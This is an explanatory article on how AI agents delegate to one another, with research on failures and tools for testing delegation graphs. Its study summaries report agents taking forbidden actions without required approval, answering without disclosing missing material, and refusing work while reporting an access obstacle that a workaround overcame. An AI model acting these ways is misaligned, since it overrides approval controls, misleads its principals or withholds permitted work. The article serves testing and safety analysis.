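# Delegation between AI agents and how to test every delegation path in a workflow

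## What happens when one AI agent delegates to another?

Software developers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model with instructions and usually some tools, which a program called harness code runs in a loop. A tool is a function in ordinary code, such as a database lookup or a command that changes a booking. The model receives the tool's name, a description and a list of arguments. It cannot run the function itself, so if its output contains a tool call, the harness code runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool call.

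A multi-agent workflow connects several agents. The entry agent receives the user's message first and can delegate by passing the task, or the whole conversation, to another agent, which may delegate in turn. Nearly every framework implements delegation through tools, so a model delegates to another agent in much the same way as it calls a function.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a library for building applications on the company's Claude models, gives four reasons to split work between agents. A research agent can read dozens of files and return only a summary, which keeps the files out of the main conversation. Agents can run in parallel, so three code reviews take only as long as the slowest one. Each agent can have specialist instructions that would be irrelevant to the others. Finally, the developer can limit each agent's tools, for example by allowing an agent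 that reviews documents to read files but not edit them. Because permissions can differ between agents, a task sent to the wrong agent may also run with the wrong permissions.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, because splitting the work among several agents early adds prompts, traces (records of what happened in a run) and points where someone has to approve an action, without necessarily improving the workflow. *Multi-agent delegation*, from Google's Genkit framework, likewise says that a single agent with several tools is usually simpler if one prompt can coordinate the whole task.

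### Handoffs

In a handoff, the receiving agent takes over the conversation. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building workflows in Python or JavaScript, the developer lists the other agents to which each agent may hand off. The library turns each entry into a tool. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent called Refund Agent appears to the model as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls that tool, the library runs any function the developer has attached to the handoff, makes the refund agent active, and continues the loop with its instructions and tools.

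By default, the new agent receives the entire conversation so far, including the call that triggered the handoff and its output, according to OpenAI's code reference. Developers can attach a filter to reduce this, for example by removing earlier tool calls. The model that hands off can also supply some data, such as a reason and a priority. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* states that this data goes to the developer's attached function and doesn't replace the receiving agent's input or change which agent receives the handoff.

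After a handoff, only the receiving agent's tools are available, so a triage agent with no tools can still start a refund by handing the customer to the refund agent. The refund agent then replies to the customer directly and returns no result to the triage agent. The triage agent regains the conversation only if the developer has also declared a handoff back to it and the refund agent's model uses that handoff.

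Other frameworks make the same distinction. Docker's *Handoff Tool* lets the receiving agent continue with the user directly, while a separate Docker tool, `transfer_task`, delegates a task and collects the result.

### Agent-as-tool calls

When an agent uses another agent as a tool, it keeps control and calls the second agent as it would call any function. In OpenAI's example, a research assistant calls a summarizer, and only the assistant talks to the user. The assistant's model puts the text to summarize in the call's arguments. The harness then starts the summarizer in a separate loop, waits for its final answer and returns that answer to the assistant as a tool result. The assistant's model then continues, and it may quote the summary, rewrite it or leave it out.

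Agents share much less context this way. According to Microsoft's documentation of the pattern, the inner agent does not automatically receive the outer agent's conversation, and the outer agent receives only the inner agent's final text, without its reasoning or tool calls. In Strands Agents, another framework, the inner agent also starts each call from a clean context by default, so it has no memory of earlier calls. Some frameworks let developers change these defaults. Genkit, for example, has a setting for how many recent messages to forward, which its sample code sets to four.

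A handoff can give the specialist a long and mostly irrelevant conversation, whereas an agent-as-tool call can omit details it needs. For example, if a customer mentions a bad knee in her first message and the outer model doesn't include this in the arguments, the inner agent will pick a seat without that information.

A sub-agent's permissions depend on its own instructions and tools, regardless of what the calling agent has. Failures return to the calling agent the same way results do. Genkit, for example, returns a sub-agent's failure as tool output and leaves the developer to write instructions for handling it, such as retrying, choosing another specialist or asking the user. If the instructions don't cover the failure, the response depends on what the calling agent's model generates.

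### Sub-agents created at run time

In both forms so far, the developer named the receiving agent in advance. Anthropic's library does not require this. The main agent delegates through a single tool called `Agent`, and each call starts a new sub-agent. The developer can define types of sub-agent beforehand, each with a description and a list of tools. If a call names no type, it starts a built-in general-purpose sub-agent. Either way, the main agent's model writes the sub-agent's task when it makes the call.

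The model also decides how many sub-agents to start, and a sub-agent can start others, so one request can grow into a tree. Anthropic sets default limits of three layers below the main agent and 20 sub-agents running at once. The harness code enforces both limits, however the model behaves. Within them, Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models did, according to the same documentation. As a result, testers cannot list all the possible delegations before the run.

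The parent agent stays in charge, as in an agent-as-tool call, but by default it does not wait for the sub-agent, which works in the background and reports back in a later turn. The parent passes down only the text of the task. The sub-agent also loads its own instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's standing instruction file. It does not receive the parent's conversation unless it is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of that conversation. Only the sub-agent's final message returns to the parent, which may condense it further before the user sees it.

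Permissions are more complicated here than in the other two forms because two systems overlap. The first is the tool list. A sub-agent gets the tools named in its definition or, if the definition names none, whatever tools are available to sub-agents in general. The second is the permission mode, which determines what actions need a person's approval. A sub-agent inherits the main conversation's mode unless its definition sets another, and even that setting can be overridden. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, if the main conversation runs in `bypassPermissions`, one of the most permissive modes, its sub-agents do too, whatever their definitions specify. Someone who audits only the definition could badly misjudge what the sub-agent may do.

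In Claude Code, a user's approval of a sub-agent's request can also extend to the main conversation. When a background sub-agent needs permission, the request appears in the main session under the sub-agent's name. If the user's answer lasts beyond that one call, Claude Code applies it to the whole session.

### What the code fixes and what the model chooses

For handoffs and agent-as-tool calls, the code determines which agents each agent can delegate to. An ordered pair of agents (*a*, *b*) is a delegation edge if the developer has declared that *a* can delegate to *b*. In OpenAI's library, the standard `handoff()` function always leads to the one agent that the developer passed to it. An agent with several possible destinations therefore needs several handoffs, and the model picks among them. The developer can also switch an edge on or off for a given run with the `is_enabled` setting,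 which accepts a function, so the code can make different edges available for different customers.

The model decides whether to delegate and to which agent. It relies mainly on the short description attached to each agent, and Microsoft cautions that a vague description may lead the model to call the wrong agent or none at all. OpenAI supplies a paragraph about handoffs for developers to paste into their agents' instructions, because models respond more reliably when the instructions mention handoffs. Anthropic's troubleshooting notes cover cases where Claude does the work itself instead of delegating. One Anthropic page says that naming a sub-agent in the prompt guarantees its use, but another says that Claude still decides in that case and that only a special @-mention guarantees it. The second account seems safer to rely on.

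*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a case in which a model did not delegate. In one of the paper's workflows, a general assistant can hand Spanish speakers over to a Spanish-language agent. When the researchers sent it a request in Spanish for help translating a paragraph into Spanish, the assistant, running on the small model gpt-4.1-mini, replied in Spanish itself instead of handing the user over. A user would probably have been content with that reply.

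The same message can also take different routes at different times. A language model normally produces its output by sampling from probabilities, so identical inputs can lead to different tool calls. Kahani and Bagherzadeh caution that repeated runs of their tests may occasionally leave different traces. The inputs are also seldom identical, because the model receives the message together with the agent's instructions, the earlier conversation and the available tools, and a difference in any of these can change its choice.

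### The customer-service workflow

A small airline chatbot from the OpenAI Agents SDK repository, in the file `examples/customer_service/main.py`, makes all this concrete. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use it as their running example, and AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent* reproduces the code with the company's monitoring added. The workflow has three agents. The triage agent is the entry agent and has no tools except its handoffs. The FAQ agent has `faq_lookup_tool`, which returns stock answers about baggage, the plane's seats and wifi. The seat-booking agent has `update_seat`, which changes a passenger's seat. The agents delegate only by handoff, along four edges:

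| Delegation edge | When the agents should use it |
|---|---|
| triage → FAQ | the customer has a general question about the airline |
| triage → seat-booking | the customer asks to change seats |
| FAQ → triage | the FAQ agent cannot answer the question |
| seat-booking → triage | the customer asks about something other than the seat change |

No edge joins the two specialists directly. A customer who needs both has to pass through triage.

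Suppose a customer types "I'd like to change my seat." The program gives the message to the triage agent, whose model can answer, call `transfer_to_faq_agent` or call `transfer_to_seat_booking_agent`. The model calls the seat-booking function. The library then runs a function that the developer has attached to this edge. It generates a fake flight number, where a real airline would look one up, and stores it in a record that all the agents' tools share. The seat-booking agent then takes over with the conversation so far and, following its instructions, asks for the customer's confirmation number.

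That question ends the first run. The program saves which agent spoke last and sends the next message straight to it, so the customer's reply, which gives a confirmation number and asks for seat 14C, skips the triage agent. The seat-booking agent's model calls `update_seat` with both values. The function writes them into the shared record, checks that a flight number is present, and returns a confirmation, which the agent passes on to the customer.

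Because of the last-speaker rule, a message's route also depends on when it arrives. As an opening message, "How big can my bag be?" should go from triage to the FAQ agent in one handoff. Right after the seat change, the same message goes to the seat-booking agent, which should hand the customer back to triage, which should then hand her to the FAQ agent. But the seat-booking agent's model might instead answer from general knowledge without delegating, and that answer may not match the airline's rules. Some messages are ambiguous from the start. "Can I sit in an exit row?" might be a question for the FAQ agent, whose tool has the exit rows on file, or a request to change seats.

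Suppose a developer's only test for this workflow is the seat change, and it passes. The customer has her seat and the final answer is correct, but the trace contains only one of four possible delegations. The workflow never used the edges to and from the FAQ agent, and the seat-booking agent never returned the customer to triage. The FAQ agent could have a misleading description, or no tool at all, and the test would still pass. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that a workflow may complete its task while some delegation paths remain unexplored, which makes task success a poor proxy for how much of the structure a test has exercised.

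The gap becomes a bigger problem once somebody edits the code. A developer who finds the detour through triage clumsy might add a one-line direct edge from the FAQ agent to the seat-booking agent, but leave out the attached function that supplies the flight number. A customer who asks which rows are exit rows, and then asks to move to one, would then reach `update_seat` with no flight number on record. The check would fail, but only after `update_seat` had written the new seat into the shared record. The seat-change test would still pass because it doesn't go through the FAQ agent.

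## What goes wrong when agents delegate, and how much of it is tested?

The missing flight number in the airline workflow would be an ordinary programming mistake, but many delegation failures can happen even when the code is correct. On edges that the developer declared, the model can choose the wrong agent, keep a task it should have passed on, leave out something the next agent needs, or send a task in circles. Agents can also delegate where nobody declared an edge, or misuse another agent's permissions, but those cases require different tests.

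*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. System design problems, such as an agent disobeying its task or role, or a workflow having no stopping condition, make up 44.2% of the failures. Breakdowns between agents make up 32.3%, and missing or incorrect checks on results make up 23.5%.

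Coordination accounts for about a third of the failures, but the groups don't separate it cleanly from single-agent faults. The between-agents group includes agents that drift off their task (7.4% of all failures), which an agent can also do alone. A missing stopping rule counts as system design, even if it leaves two agents passing a task back and forth. One agent withholding information from another accounts for less than 1% of failures. That figure may be too low, because a weakened requirement is hard to spot in a trace if the message still mentions the topic.

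### Wrong recipients and missing delegations

A model chooses which agent to delegate to mainly from names and short descriptions, so its choice can change with the wording of the request, the descriptions or the number of alternatives. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found that all three affected the choice in more than 2,500 recorded runs. Their agents ran on Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Each had private files and tools, and could look up the other agents in a directory and send them messages.

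This setting is looser than a declared workflow because the agents acted for different people or organizations, sometimes with opposed interests, and found each other through a directory instead of declared edges. The researchers claim only that these failures occur and give no general rates. Still, the decision resembles the one on a delegation edge, because in both cases a model reads a list of agents and decides whether to contact one.

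In some scenarios, agents were added while the team was working, and the new agents often disrupted routing that had worked before. Adding one edge can therefore break another whose code hasn't changed. For instance, if the airline added an agent for special requests, the triage agent's model might start sending some of the seat changes to the new agent.

A request can also reach a suitable agent and still ask for the wrong thing. Some lead agents asked a specialist to analyze material that only the lead had, when they should have asked about the specialist's own files. Some specialists pointed out that they didn't have the material, but others answered from the lead's short briefing without saying so. A trace of such a run would still show a completed delegation between the right two agents.

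The evidence on missing delegations is stronger. In the study's legal scenarios, a lead agent had to write a document using material that other agents held. The researchers varied whether the assignment included who held the missing files. Leads tended to contact other agents when they had this information, but often contacted nobody when they didn't, even though they had access to the directory.

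One lead agent wrote in a zoning report that the text of the local ordinance had not been supplied. The only other agent in the scenario had the excerpts, but the lead never asked for them. The report still scored 0.91 out of 1, because the grading was based on the finished document and the lead could meet most of the criteria from its own files. The missing delegation left a legal document without its main source, whereas it probably did no harm in the case Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe, where an assistant answered in Spanish without handing the user over.

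Reading the agents' explanations doesn't always help either. In 46 runs, a lead running on Codex sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents, so a tester looking for a bad decision about delegation wouldn't find any decision about it in those traces.

The receiving agent can also turn down work it can do. In one scenario, the task was correctly delegated to the only agent that could reach the web. Its built-in tool for fetching pages was blocked, so it reported that it had no access and suggested asking two colleagues, neither of which had access. It never tried a command-line request, which worked for another agent in the same position, and the run scored zero.

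### Requirements that weaken on the way

Even when a task is delegated to the right agent, that agent depends on what the sender passes on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether a firm requirement stays firm when one agent passes it to another. Each task combined an office request with a rule and an unmet condition. In one, someone wants to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline, but security has not yet approved it.

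Every run had three stages. A reviewer with all the information identified the blocking condition. A second model call wrote the handoff, which is the text one stage passes to the next. An executor then chose an action from the handoff, without seeing the full policy. The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every run, and the permissions never changed, so the researchers could trace differences in the outcome to the handoff.

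In the control runs, the handoff passed on the reviewer's finding directly. The requirement survived in every control run, and no executor took a forbidden action. In the other runs, the researchers steered the handoffs into particular forms. The table shows the controls and eight of the ten altered forms, with 72 or 120 runs for each altered form.

| What the handoff did | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action taken |
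|---|---|---|
| Passed the finding on directly (controls) | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarized the finding over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Put an existing plan ahead of the requirement | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Put a deadline ahead of the requirement | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Suggested that everyone already agreed | 35.0% | 25.0% |
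| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarized the finding but kept its structure | 27.8% | 0% |

The middle column combines two kinds of damage. Sometimes the handoff left out part of the requirement, such as who could give the approval. In other cases it kept the whole requirement but reduced it to a caveat. In the vendor example, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

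Weakening more requirements did not always lead to more forbidden actions. Summaries over several stages weakened nearly every requirement but led to about half as many forbidden actions as handoffs that left the approval to the next agent. This may be because a vague summary gives the executor less reason to go ahead than a note that leaves the approval for someone to handle later.

The researchers then replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, to see what would help. With no change, executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. That fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: the instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person responsible for it, and a safe alternative. In a related comparison, the instruction to stop was enough on its own, but restating the unmet condition without it still led to a forbidden action in 73.4% of runs. So a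 model told that approval is missing may also need to be told not to send.

Adding a gentle reminder to check for authorization to the executor's instructions also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but the handoffs were as damaged as before. A test that checks only the final action would pass, yet if another agent later received the same handoff without the reminder, nothing would stop it from taking a forbidden action. To catch this fault, a test has to check both the handoff text and what the receiving agent does.

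These percentages measure what happens once a handoff has taken one of these forms. They don't measure how often that happens when nobody steers it. The researchers had also told the executor to treat caveats as non-blocking, so it was likely to ignore any requirement that became a caveat. The summaries "over several stages" came from a single model response that simulated the stages. Results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, DS-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on took forbidden actions in 58.3% of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini took none.

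The form of delegation probably also matters, although Sun and colleagues did not compare the forms. If a handoff passes on the whole conversation, the receiving agent could still read the original finding. Agent-as-tool calls and sub-agents seem riskier.

Shekkizhar and colleagues saw information get lost without steering of this kind. In one customer-service scenario, a coordinator asked a legal specialist about a discount and received a conditional approval, with a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewals. The coordinator never forwarded the approval to the agent in charge of the customer record, and the final record failed the checks on those terms. Both agents had received messages from the coordinator, so a count of the edges used would have included both and missed the failure.

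### Does passing on everything help?

An obvious remedy is to give the receiving agent the entire record. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by having one model take over a half-finished programming task from another. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. Both models had the same role, prompts and tools, so the experiment tests switching models mid-task and applies to delegation between roles only by analogy.

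The researchers used two pairs of models, each with a weaker and a stronger model: Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI. They switched models at seven points in the task. The second model always started with the files as the first had left them, and received either the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it, or no record. The pass rates below cover only the tasks still unfinished at the switch.

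| Switch | Pass rate with the full record | Pass rate with no record |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker model's record, though only slightly in the Claude pair. The weaker models did better with the stronger model's record. In the Claude pair, having Opus continue from Haiku's full record cost an average of $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks and cost an average of $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work.

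So a developer who passes on a whole conversation to preserve one requirement may also pass on the sender's mistakes. For a requirement that must hold, a short statement with the four pieces of information that Sun and colleagues restored seems better, although neither study compared such a statement with a full transcript in a workflow with several roles.

### Endless loops

If the airline's triage agent keeps sending a question to the FAQ agent, and the FAQ agent keeps sending it back because it can't answer, the customer never gets a reply, even though every delegation follows a declared edge. OpenAI's library can stop this loop by limiting the number of turns, and other frameworks have similar settings. But developers sometimes leave these limits out, switch them off or attach them to the wrong part of the program.

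*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for unlimited loops by analyzing code without running it. The tool first translates a Python project into a common set of records covering model calls, tool calls, agent runs, changes to stored data, the conditions that keep a loop going, and any limits. A delegation loop often contains no loop statement, because the repetition comes from what the framework does with a list of handoffs or graph edges. The researchers therefore had to model how eight frameworks behave.

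IAL-Scan then connects the records in a graph and searches for groups of nodes that can all reach one another, including single nodes that link to themselves. Execution can repeat only within such a group. The tool keeps a group if it can be reached from the agent's normal starting point and includes agent activity, a costly step such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history.

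The last step is to look for a limit that covers the whole loop. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, since the model may never produce that output. A limit on only part of the loop isn't enough either. If an agent may take ten turns each time another agent calls it, but nothing restricts the number of calls, each call will end but the outer loop can still go on forever.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 GitHub repositories. The graph search produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 helped narrow to 74 reports. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six cases had an effective limit in a place the tool had trouble recognizing, such as a framework's default setting.

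Precision doesn't measure how many loops the tool missed. Hou and colleagues checked 239 other places that two methods based on language models had flagged, and found seven more real loops. The filtering by GPT-5.5 also varied somewhat, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

Delegation caused only a minority of the 68 confirmed loops. Fourteen were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns, and another five involved delegation, evaluators or the code that runs agents. Retries (17) and repeated tool calls (16) were more common, and a single agent can get stuck in either. The loops were confirmed by reading the code, which shows that they could run without limit, but not that any of them has.

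A turn limit saves money but doesn't get the task done. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe coordinators that kept asking the same agents for material after being told it was unavailable. In growing teams, this sometimes spread until all the agents were querying one another and none submitted anything. IAL-Scan doesn't look for stalls that show only in what the messages mean, so finding them requires running the workflow.

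### How much of this developers test

Delegation can also fail in the harness code that carries it out. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well developers test this code in ten large open-source agent systems, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Roo Code. On average, the projects' own tests ran 49.48% of all lines and 36.84% of branches, which are the possible outcomes of conditions such as `if` statements.

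The researchers also looked separately at code whose behavior depends on a model's output, where tests covered 44.27% of lines and 41.18% of branches. They then planted small faults in this code, one at a time, and reran the tests, which caught an average of 33.60% of the faults (the mutation score). Scores ranged from 3.58% for RD-Agent to 70.94% for Kimi Code. Many of the undetected faults were in code that no test ran, but others were in code that the tests did run, so covering a line doesn't guarantee that a test will catch a fault in it.

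The results closest to delegation come from a random sample of 700 conditions in the model-dependent code. The researchers classified 98 of them as orchestration, the logic that coordinates an agent's workflow. Tests tried every outcome of only 14 of these conditions and some outcomes of another 22, and never reached the other 62. Tests covered conditions that handle tool calls more thoroughly, trying every outcome of 63 out of 165.

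These numbers are limited evidence about how well delegation edges are tested. Five of the ten systems have only one agent, so the orchestration group probably includes plenty of code unrelated to delegation. All ten projects also rely heavily on prepared responses in place of a live model. Such tests can check that the code starts the refund agent when a response calls for it, but even with full coverage of the harness code, they can't show whether a live model would call for it.

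Orchestration is hard to test because each test needs so much setup. To test a tool call, a developer can read the tool's list of arguments and write a valid example. To test what happens when an airline's seat-booking agent hands a customer back to triage after a failed seat change, the developer needs a prepared response in which triage makes the first handoff, a conversation containing that handoff and its result, a record showing that the seat-booking agent is active, a tool that fails in a realistic way, and a second prepared response that hands the customer back. If any of these has the wrong format or contradicts the others, the code may fail before it reaches the condition under test.

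Xiong and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between projects. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that produce valid model responses, play out sequences of them and imitate outside services. OpenClaw's tests also use many stand-ins, but these are more ad hoc, so its developers may have to build a new setup for each case. The explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of two projects. Kimi Code is also a single-agent system, so its good scores don't show that such helpers would be enough for a workflow with many delegations.

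The researchers built a test generator, HarnessTester, around the same idea. It finds model-dependent code that the existing tests miss and has a language model write new tests for it. It prompts the model to respect the formats, stored data and order of calls that the rest of the code requires, and lets the model look up definitions in the project. With two hours per project and GPT-5-mini as the model, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points. It also fully covered another 27 of the 98 orchestration conditions, bringing the total to 41. The other 57 still have at least one untested outcome.

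To see whether the new tests find real bugs, the researchers collected 250 that developers had already fixed in the ten systems. They told each generator where the bug was, but not what it was or how the developers had fixed it. HarnessTester found 43 and missed 207, while the best general-purpose generators found two. A version of HarnessTester without the guidance and lookups found 15, so much of the advantage seems to come from building valid setups.

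It also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the systems, for about $82 in model costs. Of these, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the researchers submitted the paper. One bug in Browser Use, a system that operates a web browser, left secret values in the saved history if they were inside a nested list. That bug is unrelated to delegation, and it is unclear how many of the others involve delegation because the paper breaks them down only by project.

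## How is the delegation graph recovered from a workflow's code?

Xiong and colleagues could measure test coverage because anyone can count the lines and branches in a program's source. There is no ready-made count of the delegations a workflow allows. A developer who knows that the tests used three delegations therefore needs a graph, with agents as nodes and delegations as edges, to find out how many were possible.

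A person can draw the airline chatbot's graph by hand in a few minutes. Larger workflows have agents in many files, and the drawing goes out of date whenever somebody edits the code. Researchers have therefore built tools that recover the graph automatically.

### Why a call graph misses delegation

Programming tools have long produced call graphs, which record which functions call which others. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program written for OpenAI's library to show why these graphs miss delegation. In the program, a research agent can search the web, and an operations agent can send email. The research agent's definition contains `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]`, and the program starts the research agent with a user's request.

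No line of this program calls the operations agent. A call graph would show the program creating two agents and starting the library's loop. The transfer happens inside that loop, and only if the model's output names the handoff tool. To find the edge, an analysis tool must be built to interpret `handoffs` as this library does. Other frameworks represent delegation differently, so Hou and colleagues had to model eight of them to find endless loops.

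General-purpose tools find few of the bugs in this kind of structure. For *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 135 workflows with known bugs in how their steps connect or share data. CodeQL, a tool for searching code for defects, found about 7% of the bugs, and 17% after the researchers extended it to read workflow graphs directly. The frameworks' built-in checks found none.

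### Importing the program and inspecting its agents

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's extractor imports the workflow's Python file, which creates the agent objects without sending any of them a message. It then starts at the entry agent, reads that agent's tools and handoffs, and does the same for every agent it finds. In the airline workflow, the triage agent leads to the FAQ and seat-booking agents. Both lead back to triage, which the extractor has already visited, so it stops with three agents and four edges.

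It writes the result to a file called a manifest and converts that into a coordination graph:

`G = (V_A, V_T, E_allow, E_restrict, E_del)`

`V_A` and `V_T` are the sets of agents and tools. `E_allow` and `E_restrict` contain the agent-tool pairs that the workflow allows and forbids, and `E_del` contains the delegation edges. A later version of the method, in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), adds a sixth element for details such as instructions and the format of each tool's arguments. Some of that detail is missing from the manifest, where the airline's two specialists have the same prompt hint even though their jobs and instructions differ in the original program.

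Importing the code gives the extractor the finished objects, including any edges added after an agent was defined. If two agents hand off to each other, the code must add one of the edges this way, because the first agent is defined before the second exists. But the program has to import without errors, with all its dependencies installed, and agents that the code creates only when a user sends a message won't exist yet.

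The researchers tried the extractor on ten workflows from OpenAI's examples and public projects, with 49 agents, 47 tools and 41 delegation edges in total. Every graph it produced was well-formed, meaning that every edge connected declared agents or tools and no agent-tool pair was both allowed and forbidden. This is a weak test because a graph with a missing edge could pass, and the researchers report no comparison with graphs drawn by hand.

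Their test runs point to at least one extraction mistake. In a value-investing workflow, the extractor listed some handoff-like objects as ordinary tools, which the test harness then couldn't call. A missing edge would be harder to notice because the tests run on copies of the agents rebuilt from the extracted description, and those copies would probably lack the edge too.

### Analyzing the source code

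Wang and colleagues' tool, AgentFlow, analyzes the source code without importing the program. It recognizes 143 constructs from five frameworks, including agent definitions, handoff lists and the markers that turn a function into a tool. It then traces each name back to its definition, so that `ops_agent` in a handoff list leads to the right agent, and records the result as a fact such as `Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)`. It uses these facts to work out the connections inside each agent, then those between agents.

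The result is an agent dependency graph, which consists of three graphs over the same nodes:

`ADG = (ACDG, ACFG, ADFG)`

The nodes represent agents, prompts, models, capabilities such as tools, stored memory, and control policies such as approval rules. The component graph (`ACDG`) links each agent to its parts. The control-flow graph (`ACFG`) shows where execution can go next, and the data-flow graph (`ADFG`) shows where information can travel. A delegation edge is a control-flow edge between two agents.

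This graph contains more than the coordination graph does. In the email example, the operations agent needs approval to send anything, so the control-flow path runs from the research agent to the operations agent, through a node for the approval rule, and then to the email tool. The data-flow graph also shows that both agents can read and write the same session memory, so information can pass between them outside the handoff.

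The researchers collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and compared AgentFlow with two earlier tools on a sample of 60:

| Tool | Projects analyzed | Agents found | Control-flow edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 738 | 639 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 284 | 185 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 149 | 352 |

A tool that finds more edges isn't necessarily more accurate, because some of them could be wrong. The last column also mixes delegation edges with edges from agents to tools. Two of the researchers checked AgentFlow's graphs against the source code, but they report neither precision (the share of reported edges that are real) nor recall (the share of real edges that the tool finds).

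The researchers also used the graph to find places where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, which gives some indirect evidence of the graph's accuracy. They checked 100 of these reports, and 73 were correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the route to the tool was real, and AgentFlow had only misjudged how dangerous the tool was. The connections it reports therefore seem mostly sound, although many of these routes may involve no delegation.

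Missing connections are a bigger concern. The researchers also checked 100 agents with privileged tools that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine real risks. The causes of these misses included tools attached while the program runs and orchestration code that developers wrote themselves. In a wider sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow found 784 agents but only 50 links between them. Many projects may have agents that never delegate, or AgentFlow may be missing links, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

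### Extractors for each framework

In some frameworks, developers lay out the steps of a workflow explicitly, so an extractor mainly has to translate that layout into a common form. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents extractors for four such frameworks.

| Framework | What the developer writes | How the extractor finds edges |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | steps, edges, and possible destinations for each conditional edge | reads them from the compiled graph |
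| Google ADK | agents nested inside sequential, parallel or loop agents | walks through the nesting and flattens it into one graph |
| AutoGen | a team with a speaking order or a list of permitted changes of speaker | adds an edge for each possible change of speaker |
| CrewAI | a list of tasks, run in order or by a manager | adds edges for the order, the manager's choices, and tasks that use one another's results |

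All four extractors produce the same kind of graph:

`G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v_0, V_f)`

Here `V` is the set of steps and `E` is the set of edges. `κ_V` gives the kind of each step, such as a model call, a tool, a router or a human approval. `κ_E` gives the kind of each edge, which can be direct, conditional, parallel or loop. `T` lists the tools each step declares, `v_0` is the entry, and `V_f` is the set of exits.

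The nodes here are steps, so an edge isn't always a delegation. In CrewAI, for instance, one agent can carry out two tasks in a row, and the edge between those tasks doesn't lead to another agent. A tester would have to match steps to agents before counting delegation edges.

This is the only one of the three methods with published accuracy figures for edges. In 27 test cases, the extractors found every node and edge that researchers had annotated by hand, with no false ones. However, the test cases were stubs that briefly imitated each framework's objects, and real projects are much messier. The extractors were also less reliable at identifying the type of each step. In LangGraph, they recognize a human approval step by the word "human" in its name, so they would misclassify an approval step called `manager_review` as a model call.

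No one has measured how many delegation edges any of these methods misses in real projects. For a single workflow that imports without errors, inspecting the objects is probably safest, because the library reads the same objects when it runs. Source analysis is better for surveying thousands of repositories, where installing every project's dependencies would take too long.

### What the graph shows before any run

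Once the graph exists, standard search methods can find some faults without calling a model. Xavier and colleagues describe a workflow that sorts incoming email into urgent and normal. A developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends replies. Normal emails reach the draft step and go no further, but tests with urgent emails would all still pass.

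Agentproof finds such faults with two searches. It follows edges forward from the entry to find which steps a run can reach, then backward from the exits to find which steps can lead to an exit. A step that only the forward search reaches is a dead end or part of a loop with no way out. An exit that the forward search never reaches is also a fault. The tool prints the route to each fault so the developer can see which connection is missing.

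A similar search can check whether any route to a sensitive tool skips human approval. The tool removes every human approval step from the graph and looks for sensitive tools that are still reachable from the entry.

Agentproof found structural faults in five of 18 workflows. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the result doesn't indicate how common such faults are. Ten of the 18 had no human approval step, though some of these probably didn't need one.

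APSIS, a tool by Chen and colleagues, reads the workflow object that the framework has built and adds information about behavior, such as which inputs a step requires. Across more than 40 open-source projects, it found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. Most of the bugs involved shared data, but 11 concerned routing or termination. In NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, one workflow's last step had no edge to the end, and another workflow could never reach its end. LangGraph doesn't always warn about such mistakes. For example, it will compile a workflow containing a step that nothing leads to.

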